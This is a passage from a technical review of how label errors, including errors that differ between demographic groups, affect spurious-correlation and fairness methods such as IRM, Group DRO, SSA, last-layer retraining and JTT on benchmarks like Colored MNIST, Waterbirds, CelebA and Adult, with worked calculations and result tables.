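| 25% | 75% | 85% | 67.5% | 25% | 65% |

If labels are flipped before the colours are assigned, raising η makes the digit a weaker predictor of the recorded labels but leaves the colour as strong as before. When η exceeds 15%, the colour is the better predictor. Ordinary training should then rely on colour even with unlimited data, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the failure. If labels are flipped after the colours are assigned, the digit remains more accurate than the colour at every error rate below one half, by exactly (1 − ρ)(1 − 2η).

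Qiao and Low assume the second order in their theory, so both features become less reliable as noise increases. Their experiment on Colored MNIST probably used the first order. They describe colour as giving 85% accuracy in training, and their test labels seem to contain the same errors.

If so, their sweep mixes two effects. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from 77.8% at an error rate of 10% to 39.5% at 25%, and colour becomes a better predictor than the digit between those two rates. Any model that minimises average loss should show part of this fall. But 77.8% was already well below the 90% that a perfect digit classifier would score at an error rate of 10%, where the digit is still the better predictor. Memorisation, or a general tendency to rely on the simpler feature, may explain that shortfall. The advantage of IRM at 25% likewise combines resistance to wrong labels with giving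 up a colour cue that predicts the training labels better than the digit does.

The choice of groups also matters. In the same sweep, Group DRO reached 48.3% at an error rate of 25%, far below the 73.1% that Jo and colleagues report at the same rate. Qiao and Low used the two training environments as groups, rather than the four combinations of label and colour. Colour predicts 90% of the recorded labels in one environment and 80% in the other, while the digit predicts 75% in both, so using colour should give the lowest loss in the worst environment. When the groups are the four combinations, predicting from colour gets every example wrong in two of them.

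The best possible score also depends on how many labels are flipped. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) flips 20% of the labels before choosing the colours, so a perfect digit classifier would get 80%. Its method, EDNIL, scores 77.7% when the colour disagrees with 10% of the test labels and 75.2% when it disagrees with 90%. The small drop shows that the model uses colour very little. EIIL, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), scores higher on the first test, at 79.6%, but falls to 63.1% on the second. EDNIL's 75.2% is almost five points below the best possible score here, but it would be about the best possible if 25% of the labels were flipped.

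Other variants change the causal structure. In one variant, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) selects images so that the colour is correlated with the digit's own label instead of the final label. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) compares four versions, which differ in whether shape or colour is the invariant feature and in which of the two is more strongly correlated with the label. Ordinary training did well when the invariant feature was the simpler one, while XRM, which infers environments and then applies Group DRO, did well when it was the more complex one. For some pairs of versions, the training data alone can't show which method to use.

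To isolate the effect of annotation errors, a sweep should therefore start with digits that are already coloured, then flip the training labels, and test on correct labels. The digit would then remain a better predictor than colour throughout, so any growing reliance on colour would have to come from the training method or the limited data.

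## When the error rate differs between groups

The calculations so far assumed that every label was equally likely to be wrong, but real error rates often depend on the attribute. Jo and colleagues describe errors concentrated in minority groups as a "previously overlooked challenge" for research on spurious correlations. Fairness researchers have studied a similar problem since at least 2019. In their work, the attribute is usually sex or race, and a group is everyone with the same attribute value, so all women form one group whatever their class label. One of their results shows that requiring equal performance on each group's recorded labels can make a model less accurate and less fair. Another seems to contradict it, showing that the same requirement can recover the best possible classifier.

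Error rates can differ between groups because annotators find one group harder to judge. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care physicians 19%, and both were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. AI assistance made both more accurate but widened the gap between skin tones for primary-care physicians, so labels produced with such assistance could be more accurate on average but less equal in accuracy across groups.

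Institutions can create the same pattern without anyone misreading an image. A patient who never has a blood test can't have a positive result on record. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* that unequal testing may bias models trained on the results.

### How parity on wrong labels does harm

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give each group two error rates. The rate ε⁺ is the share of truly positive examples labelled negative, and ε⁻ is the share of truly negative examples labelled positive. They ask what happens if a developer ignores these errors and requires parity between the groups. Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of positives that the model labels positive). Equalised odds, or separation, also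 requires the same false positive rate.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, half of them positive. The labels in A are right, but a random 20% of the labels in B are wrong. B then has 500 recorded positives, of whom only 400 are truly positive. A perfect classifier predicts positive for all the recorded positives in A but only 80% of those in B. The classifier therefore looks unfair to B, and an equal opportunity constraint on the recorded labels would rule it out.

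If the groups are otherwise identical and the model uses one rule for both, no useful model satisfies the constraint. A rule with true positive rate T and false positive rate F predicts positive for a fraction T of the recorded positives in A and 0.8T + 0.2F of those in B. These are equal only if T = F, in which case the model can't distinguish positives from negatives. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues covers this for any rate of symmetric errors in B. A model with separate rules for the two groups could satisfy the constraint and stay perfect on B, but only by missing 20% of the positives in A, whose labels are correct.

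Parity on the recorded labels can also hide a real disparity. In another example from the paper, a quarter of the labels in one group are wrong, and the constrained classifier finds 50% of the recorded positives in both groups. Measured against the true labels, it finds 67% of the positives in the group with the wrong labels and 50% in the other.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. They flipped 30% of the women's labels, left the men's unchanged, and trained a classifier with and without requiring equal true positive rates for men and women.

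| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The men lost more accuracy, although all their labels were correct. We can infer from the numbers that "positive" means a low income and that about 89% of the women are positive. Labelling every woman a low earner would therefore have been slightly more accurate than the constrained classifier.

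### Correcting the loss and the constraint

Wang and colleagues propose two corrected losses. The surrogate loss replaces the loss on each recorded label with a combination of ℓ₊, the loss if the true label is positive, and ℓ₋, the loss if it is negative:

- for a recorded positive, [(1 − ε⁻)ℓ₊ − ε⁺ℓ₋] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),
- for a recorded negative, [(1 − ε⁺)ℓ₋ − ε⁻ℓ₊] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻).

Averaged over the random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. If both error rates are 20%, an example recorded as positive contributes 1.33ℓ₊ − 0.33ℓ₋, where ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the losses for a positive and a negative label. The developer has to know both rates for every group. The method also becomes unstable as the sum of a group's two rates approaches 1, because the correction divides by 1 minus that sum.

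The group-weighted peer loss needs only the sum of the two rates in each group:

[ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ) − α · ℓ(f(xⱼ), ỹₖ)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻).

Here j and k are two randomly chosen members of the same group, so the second term pairs one person's input with another person's label. A model that ignores the input does as well on these mismatched pairs as on the real ones, so with α = 1 it can't lower its loss by always predicting the more common label. The guarantee for this loss assumes that both classes are equally common in every group. Otherwise α has to be set from the base rates (the share of positives in each group) or tuned.

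The corrected constraints are less sound. Wang and colleagues estimate the true positive rate as (1 − ε⁺) times the recorded true positive rate plus ε⁺ times the recorded false positive rate. This assumes that, once the recorded label is known, the prediction gives no further information about the true class, which is false for a good model. In the example with 20% errors, the perfect classifier has a recorded true positive rate of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 20% in B, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% instead of 100%. The correction therefore widens the classifier's apparent gap to A from 20 points to 32.

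Their Theorem 2 also assumes that the error rates are the same in every group. Under that assumption, it states that equalised odds on the recorded labels guarantees equal true positive rates on the true labels. The earlier calculations with a single error rate contradict this, since even a perfect classifier failed the test within recorded classes.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a relation that avoids this assumption:

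recorded TPR = P(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) · TPR + P(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1) · FPR,

with all terms calculated within one group. To apply it, a developer needs to know how many of the recorded positives are wrong, which depends on the base rate as well as the error rates.

### The experiments with corrected losses

Wang and colleagues added errors to the training labels of five datasets, at rates between 10% and 55% that varied by class and group, and left the test labels unchanged. They trained every model for equalised odds and used estimated error rates in the corrected losses. The table gives the largest gap between groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate, in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

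| Dataset | Correct labels | Wrong labels, no correction | Surrogate loss | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5 / 83.8% | 8.4 / 76.1% | 1.4 / 76.0% | 1.7 / 75.1% |
| COMPAS arrests, two groups | 2.3 / 65.2% | 3.0 / 60.7% | 0.4 / 62.3% | 1.1 / 65.3% |
| COMPAS arrests, four groups | 5.9 / 66.0% | 12.9 / 53.7% | 2.5 / 58.8% | 1.4 / 57.6% |
| COMPAS violent crime, four groups | 0.4 / 60.2% | 7.2 / 52.2% | 7.8 / 55.4% | 0.7 / 52.7% |
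| German credit | 0.7 / 74.5% | 2.7 / 70.5% | 11.1 / 71.5% | 1.6 / 70.5% |
| Law school | 0.6 / 90.7% | 2.7 / 90.2% | 2.0 / 89.9% | 0.6 / 90.3% |

The peer loss reduced the gap in every row, and the surrogate loss reduced it in four of the six. But a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, and some of these models may be doing nearly that. About 76% of the people in Adult have a low income, so predicting a low income for everyone would be at least as accurate as both corrected models there. Knowing the true error rates can matter a lot. With them, the surrogate loss reached 81.2% accuracy on Adult with a gap of 1.5 points.

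At lower error rates, the benefit is less consistent. When only 10% of the women's labels in Adult were wrong and the men's were correct, the gap was 3.9 points without correction, 5.2 with the surrogate loss and 1.4 with the peer loss. On the original Adult labels, with no added errors, the corrections did harm, increasing the gap from 0.5 to between 3.5 and 3.8 points and reducing accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

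### When parity recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider labels that are biased against one group in one direction. Group B makes up a share r of the population and group A the rest. Their model has three steps:

1. Each group has its own best classifier, h\*. Both classifiers label the same share p of their group positive, and the true label differs from the answer of h\* with the same probability δ, at random. The base rates are therefore equal.
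2. The training data include every example from A, but each positive from B only with probability β₊ and each negative from B only with probability β₋.
3. Of the positives from B that remain, a random share ν get a negative label. All other labels are right.

With unlimited data, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased labels, subject to equal opportunity on those labels, is h\* if

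(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₊(1 − 2ν) − δβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₋ − δβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If B is at most a quarter of the population and δ is below one third, both conditions hold for any amount of this bias short of removing or relabelling all the positives. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the conditions remain sufficient when δ varies from person to person, as long as δ stays below a limit that is less than one half and the base rates stay equal.

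For example, suppose A has 800 people and B has 200, with p = 50%, δ = 10% and no missing data, and 60% of B's positives are recorded as negative. Of the 100 people in B whom h\* labels positive, 90 are really positive, but only 36 have a positive label. Ordinary training would therefore label everyone in B negative, which makes 28 fewer errors on the recorded labels than h\* does. Under equal opportunity, it would have to label everyone in A negative as well, which adds 320 errors. Group A is correctly labelled and large enough that these added errors outweigh the 28 avoided in B.

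The constraint also has to allow h\*, and it does. The errors mislabel B's positives at random, so those that keep their label are a representative sample, and h\* finds 90% of the recorded positives in both groups. Equalised odds would rule h\* out, because B's recorded negatives include the mislabelled positives, which gives h\* a false positive rate of 40% in B on the recorded labels, compared with 10% in A.

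Giving each recorded positive in B a weight of 4 also works. It makes the recorded base rates equal, as the weights of Makar and colleagues do, and ordinary training then recovers h\*. Blum and Stangl show that this succeeds when the only bias is mislabelled positives or missing positives, but can fail when both labels and inclusion are biased. For instance, if half of B's positives are mislabelled and two thirds of its negatives are missing, a true base rate of 25% is still recorded as 25%, so the weights change nothing.

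### Which errors make the difference

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues and the result of Blum and Stangl disagree because only the first allows some recorded positives to be really negative. In Blum and Stangl's model none are, so the last term in Sharma and Deshpande's formula is zero and the true positive rate measured on the recorded labels equals the real one. With errors in both directions, the measured rate mixes the true and false positive rates. Equal base rates can't explain the disagreement, since both results assume them. Blum and Stangl's use of separate classifiers can't either, since symmetric errors ruled out even a perfect pair of them.

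*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) extends this to other fairness constraints. If the only label errors are positives in the disadvantaged group mislabelled as negative, a decision rule trained to satisfy equal true positive rates or demographic parity also satisfies that constraint on the correct labels. This does not hold for equal false positive rates or equalised odds.

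The direction of the errors also matters for spurious correlations. If annotators mislabel only landbirds on water, every bird labeled as a landbird is one, but some birds on water labeled as waterbirds are actually landbirds. A penalty that compares only birds labeled as landbirds across backgrounds would still allow a perfect classifier, but a penalty that also compares birds labeled as waterbirds would not.

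### Limiting what the model knows about the group

Recent experiments confirm that uncorrected one-sided errors do substantial harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group affected equal opportunity considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, explain how such bias reaches a model that never receives the attribute directly. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each with a score from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average of b points. In theory, this increases the model's bias by 2b times a factor between 0 and 1, which measures how far cues such as names and pronouns change the gender a model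 infers from the application. For ordinary text embeddings, the factor was 0.91. At b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants. This agrees with Jones and Glocker's finding that biased labels do more harm when the group is easy to recognise.

Removing gender from the embeddings pushed decisions towards demographic parity and selected a group with lower true scores than the group selected by the method that Isley and colleagues recommend. In their method, a language model scores each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. Models trained on those scores had almost no measurable gender bias at any value of b. The method works less well when the bias is tied to one of the criteria. The criteria include applicants' subjects, and when the researchers rewarded applicants from male-dominated subjects, the quality of the selected group fell.

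### Biased labels or a real difference?

In the example with 800 and 200 people, the observed base rate is 50% in A and 20% in B. Blum and Stangl assume that the true rates are equal, so a developer can infer that 60% of B's true positives are labelled negative. But the same data could come from correct labels and a true base rate of 20% in B. The best classifier would then label everyone in B negative, and enforcing equal opportunity would add 28 real errors instead of preventing them. As with the choice of causal graph, more data of the same kind can't settle which explanation is correct.

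Different combinations of true probabilities and error rates can produce the same recorded data, so the data alone cannot identify the error rates. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) notes that assuming a specific model form, such as logistic, can make the error rates identifiable, but small departures from that form can change the estimates greatly. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title even though it assumes that errors depend only on the true class.

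Automatic estimates don't avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues estimate error rates with confident learning, which trains a model on the recorded labels and counts the examples where it confidently predicts a different label. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the same technique to diagnose bias in outlines drawn on images, without knowing in advance what form the bias takes. But if a group's labels are consistently wrong, a model may learn to predict the same wrong labels. *GFLC* (2025), a method that corrects labels with group-dependent errors, is designed to improve the trade-off between performance and demographic parity. Demographic parity is a reasonable target if the true base rates are equal, but otherwise pursuing it could change correct labels.

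In criminal justice, outside evidence can help separate label bias from real differences between groups. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, point out that data on reoffending record arrests, not offences. They cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor. The same gap in arrests could therefore be mostly label bias for drug offences but mostly a real difference in offending for violent crime.

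Where such evidence is missing, Fogliato and colleagues recommend testing how conclusions change with the assumed bias. They did this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, assuming for simplicity that only white defendants had unrecorded offences. If an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, both races would have the same reoffending rate. Yet the gaps in the tool's error rates would grow under most ways of dividing the hidden offenders between high and low risk scores.

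Several imperfect labels for each example can replace a verified one, but only under assumptions about their errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows each source of labels to have its own bias, but requires their errors to be independent given the true label and the example's recorded characteristics. Two annotators who independently miss 60% of the positives in B would disagree about 48% of them. If both miss the same positives, they agree, and comparing their labels would not reveal the mistakes.

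## Training by group when class labels are flipped

The most direct way to use auxiliary labels is to change how much each group counts during training. With correct labels, this raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from between 60% and 70% to about 90%. Four studies have tested what happens when a share of the class labels is flipped at random, and their results range from a small drop in accuracy to accuracy no better than random guessing. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the whole network or only its last layer is trained on the wrong labels.

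### Balancing, Group DRO and last-layer retraining

The simplest method is to balance the groups. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) tests two versions. Group upweighting multiplies the loss on each example by n/n_g, where n is the size of the dataset and n_g is the size of the example's group. In the Waterbirds training set, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 86 and a landbird on land gets a weight of 1.4. Group downsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Another option is to draw the same number of images from each group at every training step. All of these methods also balance the classes, whereas the weights of Makar and colleagues keep the class shares unchanged.

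Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, focuses on the worst group by adjusting the weights during training. Each group has a loss L_g and a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. After each batch, the algorithm updates them with a step size s:

q_g ← q_g · exp(s · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(s · L_h).

It then updates the model to reduce the weighted loss Σ_g q_g · L_g. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and one has a loss of 2 while the others each have a loss of 0.1. With s = 0.01, the high-loss group's weight would grow from 25% to 69% in 100 steps if the losses stayed the same.

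Last-layer retraining starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. It freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's features into a prediction, and refits that layer on balanced data. The idea is that the network has often learned to recognise the bird, even if its last layer relies too much on the background.

Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) is for datasets where only a small subset of examples has attribute labels. It estimates the attribute of the remaining examples, combines the estimates with the class labels to form groups, and applies Group DRO.

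Jo and colleagues collected these results for the standard benchmarks, mostly from the original papers. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% / 97.3% | 47.7% / 94.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% / 92.7% | 89.3% / 92.6% |
| SSA | 89.0% / 92.2% | 89.8% / 92.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% / 97.0% | 80.7% / 90.6% |

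Last-layer retraining can't make up for features that the network never learned, and it does less well on CivilComments. In this dataset, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the attributes are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. Last-layer retraining has a worst-group accuracy of 58.0%, about the same as ordinary training (58.6%) and well below Group DRO (69.0%).

### What balancing does to flipped labels

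Flipping class labels fills the observed minority groups with mislabelled majority examples, and balancing the groups then gives those examples a large weight. The next table shows, for each kind of image in the Waterbirds training set, the share of the weight that falls on correctly labelled images. It assumes that the developer forms the four groups from the flipped labels and gives each group the same total weight.

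| True group | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 53.3% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 71.6% | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 97.0% | 90.8% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 98.6% | 93.8% | 84.1% |

The correct label stays ahead in every case, as it did in the earlier calculation for Makar and colleagues' weights. But its lead almost disappears for landbirds on land, which make up 73% of the training set and are normally the easiest group. If the true labels defined the groups, every row would be 90%, 80% and 70%.

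Flipped labels also limit how far group DRO can reduce the loss in the worst observed group. With 10% of the labels flipped, even a model that recognises every bird and background perfectly can't get this loss below about 0.65. With 20% flipped, the limit is 0.68. A model that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69, so learning to recognise birds barely lowers the objective. Group DRO also shifts weight away from the images on water, where lower losses are possible. If the groups came from the true labels, the limits would be 0.33 with 10% flipped and 0.50 with 20%.

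### Balanced training on real images

Qiao and Low followed their Colored MNIST experiments with tests on photographs and text. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on data from several environments, drawing equally many examples from each environment at every step. In one version, the environments were the four groups themselves, so ordinary training became group-balanced training. The other version had two environments, each with half of every majority group, but one had a third of the minority examples and the other had two thirds. Drawing equally from these two environments hardly changes the balance between groups, so this version is close to ordinary training.

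The table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, for ordinary training on each version.

| Dataset and environments | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, four exact groups | 86.7% / 91.9% | 61.4% / 63.6% | 48.8% / 50.3% |
| Waterbirds, two mixtures | 81.5% / 90.3% | 64.6% / 73.5% | 50.4% / 55.7% |
| CelebA, four exact groups | 88.1% / 93.5% | 63.1% / 67.2% | 50.2% / 52.3% |
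| CelebA, two mixtures | 71.7% / 91.9% | 65.4% / 76.2% | 55.0% / 60.3% |

With correct class labels, training on the exact groups raises worst-group accuracy by 5 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. With 10% of the labels flipped, models trained on the exact groups do 2 to 3 points worse than models trained without them. On CivilComments, however, the exact groups still give an advantage of 8 points at 10% noise (67.9% against 59.8%) and 3 points at 25%.

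On Waterbirds with exact groups and 10% noise, the model becomes bad at recognising birds on any background. Its worst-group accuracy is 61.4% and its average accuracy is 63.6%, so the other three groups can't average more than about 65%. This failure differs from relying on a shortcut, which would leave the majority groups accurate.

Memorisation doesn't explain it well either. With exact groups and 10% noise, Qiao and Low's Waterbirds model reproduced 33.4% of the wrong training labels. But it also misclassified 36.4% of the test images, and a model with that error rate would match about a third of the wrong labels by chance. The two rates were also close for the two-mixture version, which reproduced 28.3% of the wrong labels and misclassified 26.5% of the test images. Qiao and Low attribute the low memorisation to pretraining and early stopping.

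The cause of the collapse is unclear. In the paper's notation, each example's environment is fixed before the labels are flipped, so the four environments would be true groups, each with 90% correct labels. If so, it is hard to see why a pretrained network would average only 67% on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images. Forming the groups from flipped labels instead would explain some of the damage, but not the fall in the two-mixture version, which did not balance anything by group.

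Flipped validation labels might explain both. The researchers chose the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. If 25% of the Waterbirds validation labels were flipped, only 46% of the images in the observed group "waterbirds on land" would show waterbirds. A perfect classifier would score 46% in that group, so a model that guessed at random, scoring 50% in every group, would be chosen over it. Qiao and Low describe adding noise only to the training environments, but their Colored MNIST test labels also seem to contain flips, so it is worth checking their code for flipped validation labels.

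The other methods in the comparison did no better. At 10% noise, Group DRO scored 61.9% on Waterbirds with exact groups, against 61.4% for balanced ordinary training. Its CelebA score was either 63.0% or 59.3%, because the paper's main table and appendix assign these results to different methods. IRM and V-REx, which were robust to wrong labels on Colored MNIST, scored 58.8% and 59.2% on Waterbirds and about 60% on CelebA. V-REx scored highest on the two-mixture versions, though, with 66.6% and 69.9%. Qiao and Low suggest that the results are weak partly because the mixtures are too similar to reveal the shortcut. Minority images make up 3.4% of one Waterbirds mixture and 6.6% of the other, compared with 10% and 20% in Colored MNIST.

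They also tested four image datasets in which the test environment does not appear in training, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Mixup had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on all four at both noise levels. IRM was usually among the weakest. On camera-trap photographs of wild animals with 25% of the labels flipped, IRM's accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 51.3% for Mixup.

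### Group DRO and SSA

Jo and colleagues trained models on flipped labels with Group DRO, and Oh and colleagues did so with SSA and with ordinary training. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, SSA | 88.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% | 74.7% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
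| CelebA, Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, SSA | 89.9% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |

Ordinary training, which ignores the groups, loses little worst-group accuracy because that accuracy is already low. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds falls only from 96.9% to 89.3% at 30% noise. From 20% noise onwards, Group DRO seems to do worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds, though the results come from two papers and may not be fully comparable. On CelebA, Group DRO stays ahead, but by only 6 points at 30% noise. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy falls from 69.0% to 50.1%.

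Worst-group accuracy falls about as steeply as would be expected from the calculation for flipped groups. With 20% of the labels flipped, Group DRO can gain almost nothing by learning, and its worst-group accuracy is 54.3%. Jo and colleagues don't specify which labels defined the groups. Their results without flips are also identical to those they list from earlier work, so part of the drop at 10% may come from a change of implementation.

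SSA's results are harder to explain. Its last step is Group DRO, run on estimated groups, yet at 30% noise on Waterbirds it is 22 points more accurate than Group DRO with known groups. Jo and colleagues argue that methods built on Group DRO share its weakness. SSA does lose accuracy under noise, by 14 points on Waterbirds and 27 on CelebA, but Jo and colleagues tested no method built on Group DRO under noise. Their extended comparison leaves out SSA and takes two other methods' results from Oh and colleagues.

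The way SSA fails fits the idea that flipped labels make the majority group ambiguous. The averages that Oh and colleagues report for Waterbirds appear to weight each group by its share of the training set, so landbirds on land carry 73% of the weight. At 30% noise, SSA's average accuracy is 77.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 74.7%. Its accuracy on landbirds on land, the easiest group for ordinary training, must therefore be between 75% and 78%, compared with at least 89% when the labels were correct.

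### Retraining only the last layer on flipped labels

Stromberg and colleagues found much smaller losses in accuracy. They took networks trained on correct labels, randomly flipped labels in a separate set of images, and refit the last layer on that set with group upweighting or downsampling. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over ten random draws of the flips.

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
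|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, upweighting | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, downsampling | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| CelebA, upweighting | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| CelebA, downsampling | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| CivilComments, upweighting | 80.3% | 80.0% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments, downsampling | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

In theory, upweighting and downsampling are equivalent with unlimited data. They differ most on Waterbirds, where the retraining set has only 1,199 images and downsampling discards some of them. At 30% noise, the standard deviation across draws is over 3 points for both methods, so the estimate of the gap between them is not very precise.

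The Waterbirds test is easier than it looks because the retraining images come from the validation set, where the background is not correlated with the class. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so at 30% noise about 60% of the images labelled "waterbird" show landbirds. But this share is the same on both backgrounds, so balancing does not make the background more useful for predicting the label.

CelebA doesn't have this advantage, because its validation set contains 8,276 men who are not blond and only 182 who are. Stromberg and colleagues gave these methods correct attribute labels but flipped some of the class labels. If the groups were defined by both labels, then at 30% noise about 95% of the "blond men" in the retraining set were not blond. After balancing, only 51% of the men who aren't blond would be labeled correctly. The retrained layer still reached 82% accuracy on its worst group.

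This is close to what the theory predicts for unlimited data, where any lead is enough. A last layer fitted to a few thousand features is far less able than a full network to fit individual wrong labels, and regularisation limits it further. It also starts from features that already separate blond from non-blond hair, so it mainly has to find the right threshold. Group DRO has to learn such features from the flipped labels, and it reached 54.8% on the same dataset at the same noise level.

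### How much the set-up matters

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Trained on flipped labels | Class labels that define the groups | Validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Low | Whole network | True ones, by the paper's notation | Correct, by the description |
| Jo and colleagues, Group DRO | Whole network | Not specified | Correct |
| Oh and colleagues, SSA | Whole network | Not specified | Not specified |
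| Stromberg and colleagues | Last layer only | Apparently the flipped ones | Correct for choosing settings, flipped for retraining |

The first three studies selected models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Qiao and Low searched 20 random combinations of settings per trial, which they acknowledge may be too few, since their Group DRO reached only 84.9% on Waterbirds without any flips. Jo and colleagues ran Group DRO with the settings from its original paper, which were chosen for correct labels, and Oh and colleagues took SSA's settings from earlier work. Stromberg and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation separately for each dataset and noise level, using a correctly labelled half of the validation set. Stronger regularisation is an obvious defence against wrong labels, so fixed settings probably understate somewhat how accurate Group DRO can be.

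The best evidence on the role of the features comes from KNN-RAD, another last-layer method from Stromberg and colleagues, which first corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbours. With features learned from correct labels, it reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 79.5% on CelebA at 30% noise. When Jo and colleagues tested it with label noise throughout training, it reached 68.9% and 70.2%. Stromberg and colleagues had expected features to be fairly robust to wrong labels. These results suggest that flipped labels can lower scores by 9 to 18 points by harming the features, before the last layer is retrained, although the two tests also used different data for retraining.

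The favourable results therefore apply mainly when a developer already has a network trained on reliable labels and has to use unreliable ones only to correct for the shortcut. Pretraining on other data is not enough by itself. The networks in the Group DRO and SSA experiments had also been pretrained on ImageNet, and they still lost much of their accuracy when all their layers were trained on flipped labels.

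## Telling mislabelled examples from rare ones

Balancing the groups requires an attribute label for every training example. Many methods avoid needing these labels by looking for minority examples among those with a high loss. A model that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land, so a high loss suggests that the shortcut fails on that example. But a wrong label can also cause a high loss, and these methods then train most heavily on mislabelled examples.

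### What a high loss picks out

Just Train Twice (JTT) is the simplest method of this kind. It trains a first model, collects the training examples that model misclassifies (the error set), and repeats them in the training data for a second model. It regularises the first model strongly, or trains it only briefly, so that the error set includes the hard examples. JTT needs attribute labels only to choose its settings.

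Suppose someone flips 30% of the Waterbirds labels and the first model relies entirely on the background. It then gets wrong every image whose recorded label doesn't match the background, about 1,535 of the 4,795. Of these, 1,367 (89%) are mislabelled majority images and only 168 are correctly labelled minority images. With its original Waterbirds settings, JTT counts each of these images 100 times when training the second model, so about 87% of the labels that model learns from would be wrong.

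A better first model would make the error set worse. If it recognised every bird, it would disagree with the recorded label only where that label was wrong, so the error set would contain only mislabelled examples. Stromberg and colleagues say this is why a noise-robust loss does not fix such methods. The loss stops the first model from learning the wrong labels, so its correct predictions on mislabelled examples count as errors, and those examples go to the second stage.

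Oh and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with correct labels, 56.5% with 10% of them flipped, 6.0% with 20% and 2.7% with 30%. Its average accuracy at 30% noise was 10.7%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so the model had learned to give mostly wrong answers, as the calculation predicts. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 15.1%, with large differences between runs.

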